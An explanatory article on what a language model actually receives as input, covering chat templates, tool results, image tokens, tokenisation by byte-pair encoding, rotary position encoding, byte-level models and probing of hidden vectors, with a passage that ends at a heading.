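# What a language model receives as input, what it represents of it, and how to find out

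## What reaches a language model and what does not

A language model is a computer program that takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, which the program handles as a single whole number. To produce a reply, a second, much simpler program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end. ChatGPT and Claude both generate replies this way.

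People usually describe language models with words for perception, saying that a model "sees" a photograph or "notices" that the user is upset. These words are convenient, but they don't distinguish between what the network received, what it computed from that input, and whether any of this changed the reply. The input is by far the easiest of the three to determine, because it consists of numbers that an engineer with access to the system can print.

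### The parts of the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017. The network first replaces each token's number with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that it learned in training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position. The network then works through a series of layers, often several dozen, and every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. A layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), lightly adapted, the stream at position t after layer ℓ is

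h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, 1, t) + a(ℓ, 2, t) + … + m(ℓ, t)

where each a is the contribution of one attention head and m is the output of the MLP.

How much a head copies from each position depends on a matching score. The head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each position it can read. A mask blocks later positions, so the vector at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides it by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to mix a third set of vectors, the "values", then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream. At the end, as *VISIT* (2023) describes, the network rescales the last position's vector and multiplies it by a decoding matrix.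 This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

All of this is arithmetic using numbers called the network's weights. In ordinary use, a conversation does not change these weights, and the network keeps nothing between requests except results stored to avoid repeating calculations.

### The identical-input test

An input channel is a route by which something outside the network can change what the network computes. A fact about the world has such a route only if it can change what the network receives. Let x and y be everything the network receives in two situations, and let f be the network with its weights. If x = y, then f(x) = f(y), so the network cannot distinguish the two situations. Suppose one person types "I'm fine" in tears and another types it while laughing. If the two token sequences are identical, the network computes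 the same probabilities for the reply. The replies may still differ, because the program that picks tokens draws at random and rounding in parallel hardware can slightly change the probabilities, but neither source of variation depends on whether the person was crying or laughing.

The test works only if x includes everything the model receives, which may be more than the visible text. *ChronoState* (2026) describes a model that receives the elapsed time as a hidden number outside the prompt, so two runs with the same text but different elapsed times have different inputs. The test also requires the same network in both runs. Training leaves a model with expectations, for instance about the likely year, but the same network has the same expectations at noon and at midnight.

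A fact can also reach a model indirectly. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model might infer how long a user was away from the number of tokens in the new message, even when nobody has written down a time. The estimate would be poor, but the message would still carry some information about the elapsed time. The test is whether the inputs differ systematically between the two situations, even if nobody has stated the fact. It can rule out that a model responds to a fact but can't establish that it does, because different inputs make different outputs possible without guaranteeing them.

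### The channels of a present-day system

The most obvious channel is text. Along with the user's message, the model receives a system prompt from the company or developer and definitions of any tools it may call. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, all of these count toward the context window, the tokens that a model can process at once. The limit is a million tokens for most of the company's current models. A fixed format called the chat template inserts markers between messages to show whether the text comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself.

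Tools and document searches add text from elsewhere to the model's input. When the model's output contains a request to call a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool and writes the result into the sequence. With retrieved documents, a search program selects what reaches the model, and it can leave out most of what is available. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the program passed on four records from a pool of twelve, so the model received nothing from the other eight.

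The model also receives its own earlier output as input. The program sends the conversation again with each new request, and the network has no other record of what it produced before. A program can therefore forge the record. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* by putting their own texts where the assistant's message goes. By the identical-input test, no network can distinguish a forged message from a genuine one that has the same tokens in the same place.

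The model's record of the conversation may also have gaps. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In its guide to harmony, the chat format of its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI instructs developers to delete this reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while a tool call is under way. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the sequence by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and strips it for older ones. When a conversation outgrows the context window, some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages and some services replace them with a summary, though the user may still see the full conversation on screen.

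A language model also receives information about the order of its tokens. Without it, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reviews a design in which the network adds a second vector to each token's embedding to encode its position. Many newer models instead include position when they compare queries with keys. Order also matters because the mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. If a question follows a photograph, the vectors for the question can draw on the photograph, but the vectors for the photograph cannot draw on the question. Anthropic's *Vision* reports that Claude works best when images come before text.

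Images and sound reach the network as vectors that a separate component, an encoder, computes from pixels or a recording. Some voice products transcribe the speech first, so the network receives only the words.

### What is absent unless someone writes it in

The time is the best-studied example of information that does not reach a language model. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an assistant had already looked something up and the user then asked a further question. Each conversation had three versions, identical except for the delay before the last question. Human annotators judged whether the assistant should look the matter up again or answer from what it had. Without timestamps, the three versions are the same input, and the models agreed with the annotators about as often as random guessing would.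 Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Only some settings reach the network, and a control panel will not show which. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the program's choice of tokens is, does not reach it, because the program applies the temperature to the scores after the last layer. It can affect later computation only through the tokens the program picks. The network does receive the reasoning level of gpt-oss, which is a line of ordinary text in the system message. Anthropic offers one setting of each kind for the length of a reply. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the max_tokens limit cuts the output off when it is reached, while a task budget puts a running countdown into the sequence, which the model can use to wrap up in time. Anthropic's service inserts a count of the room left in the context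 window for only two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Typed text also reaches a model without font, size or colour, because its characters arrive as codes by way of tokens. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the letter c. The text a model receives does not include the letter's shape, though anyone can add a description of it (round, with a piece missing on the right), which may be good enough for some purposes. A screenshot would show the font through the image channel, but only up to a point, because services shrink large pictures first. In an example from Cohere's *image inputs*, a picture of 10,000 by 20,000 pixels is reduced to 1,024 by 2,048 before the model receives it, or about one pixel for every 95 in the original.

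### A short chat, on the screen and in the network

In an invented example, a woman photographs a poster for an open-air concert, uploads the picture and types "Will it rain?" Her screen shows the photograph, her question with 14:32 beside it, a grey line indicating that the assistant is checking the weather, and then the answer that showers are likely and she should take a coat. Just before producing the first word of that answer, the network has received a sequence like the one in the table. The text in the table follows OpenAI's harmony format, and the figures for the image are calculated by Anthropic's method. The system is a composite because OpenAI trained gpt-oss, which uses the harmony format, on text alone.

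| Part of the sequence | What it contains | On her screen? |
|---|---|---|
| System message | A marker that opens a message, the role word, the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the current date, the reasoning level | No |
| Developer message | Instructions on style, and the definition of a function that fetches forecasts | No |
| User message | The role word, 1,551 vectors from the photograph, the tokens of "Will it rain?" | Yes, with a sharper picture |
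| Reasoning | The model's own output so far: the concert is in Leeds on Saturday, so a forecast is needed | No |
| Tool call | The function's name, with "Leeds" and Saturday's date | Only as the grey line |
| Tool result | The function's name in place of a role, then "rain: 70%" | No |
| Start of the reply | The opening marker and the role word for the assistant | No |

The figure of 1,551 comes from the size of the picture. Anthropic publishes code that counts one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. If the photograph measures 924 by 1,307 pixels after shrinking, the service pads the height to 1,316, the next multiple of 28, which gives 33 columns and 47 rows, or 1,551 patches. The limit is 1,568 tokens for standard models and 4,784 for high-resolution ones, so the small print on the poster might be legible to one model but not another, even though she uploaded the same file to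 both.

The sequence includes the date but not the 14:32 shown on her screen. Without the date, the model could only have guessed which date "Saturday" meant for the forecast. If she then asks "And on Sunday?", the program builds a new sequence and, under OpenAI's rule, leaves out the old reasoning. If she later asks why the assistant checked Leeds, the model has to reconstruct the reason from the poster and whatever else remains, so its explanation may be correct but isn't a record of the original reasoning.

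### How to make an inventory

For an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, checking what the model receives is mostly routine. The first step is to render the chat template, which means running the code that turns a list of messages into a single sequence. The second is to print the token numbers and decode them one at a time. In gpt-oss, token 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates its header from its content, and 200007 closes it. These belong to a small group of tokens reserved for the format. OpenAI's *gpt oss* gives the size of the whole vocabulary as 201,088 tokens.

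A chat template can change or drop messages before they reach the model, so its output is worth checking. Li and colleagues checked every sequence in their study against the output of the model's own template. They list templates that add a default system message, move or wrap the one supplied, or merge consecutive messages. Four of the templates they used drop any system message that comes after a user's turn, so an instruction a developer puts there never reaches the model.

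The next thing to check is the surrounding program, which Li and colleagues call the harness. It may contain code that inserts dates, chooses documents, shrinks images or deletes old reasoning. The call to the network itself is also worth checking, because it may pass in something besides tokens, such as image vectors or a hidden number like the one in *ChronoState*.

None of this is possible with a closed model, so the provider's documentation has to replace the printout. The documentation can reveal what the model receives, sometimes indirectly. For example, Anthropic warns developers that a prompt with a new task budget will not match a cached one, because the budget is part of the rendered text. A cache can reuse work only on an identical opening stretch of text, so a setting that invalidates the cache is probably part of the model's input.

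The other method is to send paired inputs that differ in one respect and compare the replies. Cheng and colleagues did this with timestamps, varying only the delay. They could put the timestamps inside the template of open models such as Qwen, but for closed models they put them at the start of each message's text. A consistent difference between the replies shows that the varied item reached the model, but the lack of one shows little, since the item may have arrived and had no effect. A single pair of replies also proves very little, because replies can differ even when the input is the same. When Su and colleagues repeated 48 of their test cases without changing anything, the property they were scoring stayed the same in only 35.

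### Available, represented, used

An inventory shows what is available, meaning present in the input. Calling a property represented or used is a stronger claim. It is represented if some stated method recovers it from the network's internal vectors, and it is used if someone has shown that it changes the output. Probably the most common mistake in casual talk about language models is to assume that a model took something into account just because it was in the prompt.

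The experiment by Su and colleagues separates the claims. A model is given the record of an appointment, say a medical check-up on May 6, with notes on fasting and paperwork. The user comes back weeks later and asks how to plan the evening. In the basic condition, the prompt is identical byte for byte whatever the date, and the model can get the date only by calling a clock tool. One of the five models, qwen3-vl-plus, never called the clock after the appointment had passed, and 25 of its 26 scorable answers treated the check-up as still to come. The identical-input test predicts this failure of availability, because nothing in the sequence distinguished June from early May.

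The other four models usually did call the clock, and in further conditions the experimenters supplied the date. Su and colleagues collected 346 answers in which the date was available and the appointment was over. In 342 of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed. Yet 120 of the 346 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming, including 116 in which the model had just written that the date had passed. The failure rate varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed in 58 of 87 answers, while its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, failed in none of 84.

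Written reasoning is only a stand-in for "represented" in the strict sense, which refers to the model's internal vectors. It is a generous stand-in, because once the model has written that May 6 is past, that statement is part of the input for the rest of the reply.

The date did affect the answers. In 40 matched pairs, all 40 answers from the day before the appointment treated it as upcoming, and only 17 still did a month later. The form of the information also mattered a good deal. When the experimenters also stated outright that the appointment date had passed, the number of stale answers fell from 73 to none across 123 pairs. The models could already have worked this out from the two dates, and most had done so in their reasoning.

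Li and colleagues found the same separation in the internal vectors. They tested 25 open models, all of which received input that marked the assistant's own messages. The vectors distinguished those messages from the others in 13 of the models, and seven models could identify them when asked.

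## How text becomes tokens and vectors

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and gives each one its number. Engineers build the tokeniser before they train the network, and it stays fixed during training and conversation. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted the method for translation programs, which handled words outside their fixed vocabulary poorly.

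### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual standard, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi letter three. Sennrich and colleagues started from characters, but many current tokenisers start from the 256 possible bytes, so they can encode any text.

To build the vocabulary, a program counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and counts again. It usually ignores pairs that cross a word boundary. The engineer decides how many merges to make.

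The demonstration code by Sennrich and colleagues uses a corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Without the end-of-word marker that their version adds, the corpus has 79 symbols. The pairs e-s and s-t each occur nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest", and the code breaks the tie by taking the pair that came first. New tokens get numbers from 256 upwards, because the single bytes already use 0 to 255.

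| Merge | New token | Number | Occurrences of the pair | Symbols left in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e + s | es | 256 | 9 | 70 |
| es + t | est | 257 | 9 | 61 |
| l + o | lo | 258 | 7 | 54 |
| lo + w | low | 259 | 7 | 47 |
| n + e | ne | 260 | 6 | 41 |
| ne + w | new | 261 | 6 | 35 |
| new + est | newest | 262 | 6 | 29 |

After seven merges, "low" and "newest" are single tokens, "lower" is low-e-r and "widest" is w-i-d-est. Each merge here shortens the corpus by one token for every occurrence of the pair. *A Formal Perspective on Byte-Pair Encoding* (2023) points out that a merge can save fewer tokens when occurrences overlap. For example, the string "aaa" contains the pair a-a twice, but only one of the two can be merged.

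The tokeniser splits new text by applying its learned merges in the order it learned them, without any further counting. The word "lowest" is not in the corpus, but the merges turn its letters into l-o-w-es-t, then l-o-w-est, then lo-w-est and finally low-est, which has the token IDs 259 and 257. A grammarian would divide the word in the same place, but the algorithm uses no grammar and makes this split only because both pieces were frequent in the corpus.

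### What the cuts hide and distort

The token for "newest" is 262, and nothing about that number indicates that the word contains a w. If the word starts a sentence, its capital N is a different byte from n, so the merge of n and e doesn't apply. "Newest" then becomes four tokens instead of one: N, e, w and est, or 78, 101, 119 and 257.

Spaces have a similar effect, because many tokenisers attach a space to the front of the word that follows it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists how GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry". At the start of a text it produces str-aw-berry, but a leading space, a bracket or a capital changes the pieces. Sixteen variants of the word use 22 different tokens, and a network has to learn separately that the variants all refer to the same fruit.

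Numbers are also split unevenly. If merges alone determined the split, a common number such as a recent year might be one token and a rare one several. GPT-4's tokeniser limits this with a rule that cuts digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left. The number 1234567 becomes 123-456-7, and 12345678 becomes 123-456-78. The token 456 stands for 4,560 in the first number and 45,600 in the second, so its place value depends on how many digits follow. Grouping digits from the right, as people do when they write numbers with commas, avoids this.

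One comparison suggests that grouping digits into tokens does not explain every arithmetic error. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted the token model Olmo 3 7B into a model that receives bytes, and therefore every digit separately. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the converted model scored 68.0% and the original 73.1%, so separate digits brought no visible gain on these problems. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the general gap between the two models to the extra training rather than to the bytes.

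Even before any merges, UTF-8 uses more bytes for some languages than for others. "Where is the station?" takes 21 bytes, and the Hindi "स्टेशन कहाँ है?" takes 39, though it has fewer characters. Merges then shorten the two by different amounts, depending on how much of each language was in the sample. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) reports an average of 4.4 bytes per token for Meta's Llama 3. At that rate, the English question takes about five tokens. A tokeniser with no Hindi merges would need 39 for the Hindi question, and real tokenisers fall in between. Speakers of a language that needs more tokens pay more for the same request, because providers charge by the token, and they fill the context window sooner.

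Inflection increases the number of distinct tokens. Rabe and colleagues found that the forms of the German adjective "hoch" (high) use 19 distinct tokens, not counting capitalized forms or compounds. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, better segmentation can also improve a model's answers. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) compares a token model with one that learns its own segmentation. On a Chinese test of what a pronoun refers to, the token model scored 59.9 and the other model scored 66.3.

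### Exact, but not spelled out

Tokenisation loses no information, because a program can turn tokens back into text by looking up the bytes behind each number and joining them. For example, 259 followed by 257 can only be "lowest". *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reversible tokenisation doesn't change a text's total entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is. Changing a single letter changes the tokens, so by the identical-input test it can in principle affect the output.

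A token's number determines its spelling completely, but the network doesn't receive the table that translates numbers into letters. It can learn the spelling of token 262 only from indirect evidence in its training text, and large models learn a good deal about spelling this way. The claim that a model "can't see letters" is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that the input lacks spelling information.

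Rabe and colleagues measured how much it helps to give a model the spelling of its tokens. They added a component to each token's vector, computed from the token's first 16 bytes and their order, then trained models with and without it on the same text in the same order. In the largest pair, of about 900 million parameters (weights), the addition raised accuracy at counting a given letter in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Both models scored zero at spelling words backwards and usually wrote them forwards instead. Access to the letters evidently helps, but a model also has to learn how to use them. These were small models with little training, so their scores don't show how well a current commercial model spells.

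### Rare tokens and unusual cuts

The toy vocabulary contains some useless entries. After all seven merges, the tokens es, lo, ne and new no longer occur in the corpus, because the tokeniser has merged every instance into a longer token. A network trained on this corpus would learn nothing about what these tokens mean. Sennrich and colleagues found the same problem in real data, where "safeguar" was in the vocabulary although every instance of it had become part of "safeguard".

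Tokens can also be rare because the tokeniser's sample differs from the network's training text. Zimmerman and colleagues note that the two often come from the same corpus but don't have to. The best-known case is SolidGoldMagikarp, the name of a Reddit user, which became a single token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. It was probably frequent in the sample and almost absent from the training text. When people asked GPT-3 models in early 2023 to repeat the name, the models produced the unrelated word "distribute". The network had received the name as a single number whose vector had hardly been trained.

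A different fault arises when familiar text is split into unusual tokens. The sequences new-est and newest decode to the same word, but the tokeniser always outputs the second, so the first hardly ever occurs in training. A prompt that stops mid-word can cause an unusual split. In the toy vocabulary, "newes" becomes new-es, two tokens that the network has never received. Minixhofer and colleagues list this among the known defects of tokenisation, since a prompt that ends inside a word or on a space can lead to odd continuations.

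Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested unusual cuts. They took 8,933 English words that are single tokens for Llama 2-7B, an older open model from Meta, and fed each word to the model both whole and in two pieces. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the whole word. Both versions led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time for the fifth of the words with the most similar vectors, and 24% of the time for the fifth with the least similar ones.

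Where the word was split strongly affected the model's predictions. When "advanced" was split as "ad-vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did for the whole word. When it was split as "advance-d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The words were presented without context, and a surrounding sentence might well have helped the model recognize some of them. Still, the result shows that a network can often reconstruct a word from pieces it seldom receives. A later section follows this process through the layers.

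### From numbers to vectors

Each token's embedding is one row of a table called the embedding matrix. Token 262's embedding is row 262. The network uses the number only to look up the row, so tokens 261 and 262 need not be more alike than any other two. In the largest models that Rabe and colleagues trained, the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and each row has 1,536 entries, so the table accounts for 154 million of the 918 million parameters.

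The row for "newest" is the same wherever the word stands. To take account of position, many current models use rotary position encoding, which acts on the queries and keys inside each attention head. Take two entries of a query, (q₁, q₂), and treat them as an arrow in a plane. If the query belongs to position m, the network turns the arrow by the angle mθ:

q′ = (q₁ cos mθ − q₂ sin mθ, q₁ sin mθ + q₂ cos mθ)

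It turns the matching two entries of the key at position n by nθ. The dot product of the two turned arrows is

q′ · k′ = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos((m − n)θ) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin((m − n)θ)

The positions now appear only as the difference m − n. If both tokens shift by the same number of positions, both arrows turn by the same extra angle, so the angle between them doesn't change.

Let θ be 30 degrees, and let the query and the key both be (1, 0) before rotation. A query at position 5 rotates by 150 degrees to (−0.87, 0.50), and a key at position 3 rotates by 90 degrees to (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.50. With the query at position 12 and the key at position 10, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.50, −0.87), and the dot product is still 0.50. If the query stays at position 5 and the key moves to position 4, the distance shrinks from two to one and the dot product rises to 0.87.

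The network learns the directions of its queries and keys, so nearer tokens don't always get higher scores. If the key starts out as (0.87, 0.50) instead, the product is largest at a distance of one, and a head with these vectors would favour the token just before the current one. The model doesn't rotate the values, which carry the information a head copies.

A single pair of entries would make some different distances look the same, because an arrow that turns 30 degrees per token is back where it started after 12 tokens. Models therefore split each query and key into many pairs that turn at different speeds. Rabe and colleagues use 128 entries, or 64 pairs, and the common setting in which pair i turns by 10,000^(−2i/128) radians per token, for i from 0 to 63. The fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

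These distances are all measured in tokens. In the toy vocabulary, capitalizing "newest" turns it from one token into four, so every word before it is three positions further from every word after it.

### Models that work on bytes

Most of these problems would disappear if the network received bytes directly, but it would then have to process sequences about four times as long for typical text. A design that groups bytes inside the network can avoid most of this extra computation.

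The Byte Latent Transformer of Pagnoni and colleagues forms its groups, called patches, where the text is hard to predict. A small byte model first estimates the probability p(v) of every possible next byte v and computes the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

A new patch begins wherever H exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the G is a patch by itself, and the next patch runs from the first e to the end of the name, because everything after that e is easy to predict. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large transformer runs once per patch, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. The large transformer therefore runs less often on predictable text. Pagnoni and colleagues report that the design matched Llama 3 at equal training compute, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also report that the trained model could run with up to half the computation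 saved, with slightly lower scores.

That design still depends on a separately trained model to place the boundaries. H-Net, the system of Hwang and colleagues, learns them together with everything else. It computes a query from each byte's vector and a key from the vector before it, and sets the boundary score to

p = ½ (1 − cos(query, previous key))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. A new chunk starts when p is at least 0.5, which means that the two vectors point in clearly different directions. A yes-or-no decision is hard to train, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it as it was. H-Net gets round this by blending a chunk with the ones before it when its boundary is uncertain. Its chunks average 4.7 bytes, almost the same as the 4.6 of GPT-2's tokens. At equal computation and on the same text, a token model of 1.3 billion parameters averaged 55.5%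 over seven tests and H-Net 56.2%. A version that groups its chunks a second time reached 58.2%.

Researchers often compare such models by bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of a text. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-Net++*, report a 12% improvement on Persian by this measure over a version of GPT-2 with byte-pair encoding. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, warn against treating the measure as neutral, because it equals tokens per byte times bits per token. An untrained byte model that gives all 256 bytes the same probability needs 8 bits per byte. An untrained model with 131,072 equally likely tokens needs 17 bits per token, which is only 3.9 bits per byte if its tokens average 4.4 bytes. The second model scores about twice as well even though neither has learned anything. Among 85 trained models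 with different tokenisers, Schaeffer and Koyejo found only weak correlations between bits per byte and test scores. H-Net's test scores are therefore better evidence than its bits per byte.

Wang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers, without built-in grouping, to test how much of the benefit comes from the bytes and how much from the extra computation on longer sequences. Byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models with the same training compute. Running the token models' layers four times closed most of the gap at equal parameter count. This suggests that the advantage in general prediction comes mainly from the extra computation.

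On spelling, however, a byte model did better than the largest token model in the comparison, which had fifteen times as many parameters. The byte model scored 99.2% on CUTE, a test of manipulating letters and words, and the token model scored 80.8%. The byte models also seem to form something like tokens. When they copy a string, their middle layers draw mainly on positions near the ends of words, even if the string has no spaces.

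Receiving bytes doesn't guarantee good spelling, however. Minixhofer and colleagues tested three earlier byte models of roughly similar size, which scored between 50.8% and 54.2% on CUTE, below Olmo 3's 56.9%. Those models differed from Olmo 3 in many ways besides their input, probably including the amount of training. Bolmo, the byte version of Olmo 3, scored 78.6%, helped by training on material that resembled the test. It still scored higher than Olmo 3 after Olmo 3 was trained further on the same material.

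Byte models still generate text slowly because they normally produce one byte per step and have to fetch their weights from memory each time. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, describe ways to reduce this delay. In one, the small decoder drafts several bytes ahead, and the full model checks them in a single pass and keeps those before the first mismatch. They estimate that this cuts memory traffic by up to 77% with no loss of quality. Another version fills in a whole block of bytes in parallel and cuts memory traffic by up to 92%, with somewhat worse results. Both figures are estimates of memory traffic, not timings, and come from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still used tokens, and Kallini and colleagues, in May 2026, attributed the limited adoption of byte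 models to efficiency.

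## Reading a model's representations with probes

A language model turns its tokens into vectors, and nobody can tell what the vectors represent just by looking at them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has a vector of 4,096 unlabeled numbers at each token position. To find out whether the vector encodes some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, researchers usually train a probe, which is a small classifier or regression that predicts the property from the vector.

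### How to train a probe

The simplest kind is linear. If h is a vector from the network and the property has K possible values, a linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with one row for each value and b is a list of K constants. Each row of W picks out a direction, and a value gets a high probability when h extends far in its direction. A yes-or-no property needs only one row, w, and the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = w·h + b. If w is (2, −1), b is −0.5 and h is (1.5, 1), then s is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. A non-linear probe has one or more extra layers before the softmax, so it can also detect properties that depend on combinations of entries.

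Hewitt and Liang (2019) followed the usual procedure in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They ran ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer, on sentences in which every word is labeled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and saved its vectors for each word. They kept ELMo's weights fixed and trained a linear probe to predict the tags from the vectors for 39,832 sentences, then tested it on other sentences. The probe got 97.2% of the tags right from the first layer's vectors and 96.6% from the second layer's.

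For a property of a whole sentence, the experimenter has to choose which position to take the vector from. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token, generally a punctuation mark, because only there can the vector draw on the entire sentence. Its probes, trained on six open models, minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The first term falls as the probe gives the correct labels more probability. The second penalises large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidental patterns in the training data. α is chosen using a separate set of examples.

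A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe to label names of people, places and the like from the vectors of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. The probe's accuracy was 93.5%, but always choosing the most common label would have scored 86.1%.

### Different inputs give different vectors

Even a score far above the baseline doesn't show that the network has computed the property. A word's part of speech depends on the text, so if the vector preserves the text, a good enough probe can compute the part of speech itself. Transformers preserve the text almost completely.

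*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer language model almost surely gives different inputs different vectors at the last token position. This is the converse of the identical-input test, in which equal inputs must give equal results. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and input length, weights that start at random values from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps in training. It also assumes that every component is a real-analytic function, roughly one so smooth that its behaviour in one small region determines it everywhere. The exponentials in softmax qualify, as do the activation functions in most current MLPs, but the older ReLU function does not, because it has a sharp corner.

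The proof treats the weights θ as the variable. For two fixed inputs s and s′ with last vectors r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ), let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two inputs collide when D(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. With a single weight, D might be (θ² − 2)², which is zero only at plus and minus the square root of two, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being either number. Nikolaou and colleagues show that D isn't zero everywhere by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the inputs, in which an attention head copies the first token that differs to the last position. With random starting weights, the two inputs therefore don't collide, with probability one, and since there are only finitely many pairs of inputs, the same is true of all pairs at once. Training doesn't change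 this, because a gradient step almost never flattens a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

The theorem gives no minimum distance between the vectors, so the experiments matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 texts through six language models and compared the last vectors of about 5 billion pairs of texts. They counted vectors less than 0.000001 apart as a collision and found none. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In a harsher test on two smaller models, they took the ten texts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

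Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text from the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. Because of the mask, the first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token and does the same for each later position. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likely candidates first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the vectors of GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying the tokens in random order took more than an hour. Recovering the text from the last vector alone should be possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

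Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran SIPIT on another 100 short prompts and also recovered every one exactly. Their own method adjusts an artificial embedding until it reproduces the target vector, then looks for a real token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts when it checked up to 2,000 nearby tokens per position, and 97.5% when it checked up to 10,000 and took twice as many adjustment steps. Most errors were common function words with a leading space, which have many close neighbours in the embedding table.

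### The limits of finite precision

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round them. A vector of 4,096 entries with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries up to 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible inputs than possible vectors, and some inputs must share a vector. Nearly all of those inputs would be gibberish, so the calculation doesn't mean two ordinary documents will ever share one.

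von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how much rounding it takes. If the step between neighbouring rounded values is δ, each of the d entries moves by at most δ/2, and the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. Two vectors can merge only if these shifts close the gap between them, so if the smallest gap is m, rounding is safe when

δ < m / √d

For Llama 3.1 8B, √d is 64. Von Strauss stored the model's last-position vectors for a large sample of texts and found no collisions at the usual 16 bits per entry or after rounding to 8. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of texts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but the vectors in those models still have higher precision. Von Strauss points out that common training practices, such as clipping large gradients and updating the weights at low precision,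 fall outside the proof's assumptions. For trained models, the evidence that different texts produce different vectors therefore comes as much from the collision tests as from the theorem.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result to the model's output probabilities. In exact arithmetic, almost any change to the input changes the output at least slightly, so anyone who claims that a model uses some property has to say how large the effect is.

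### Usable information

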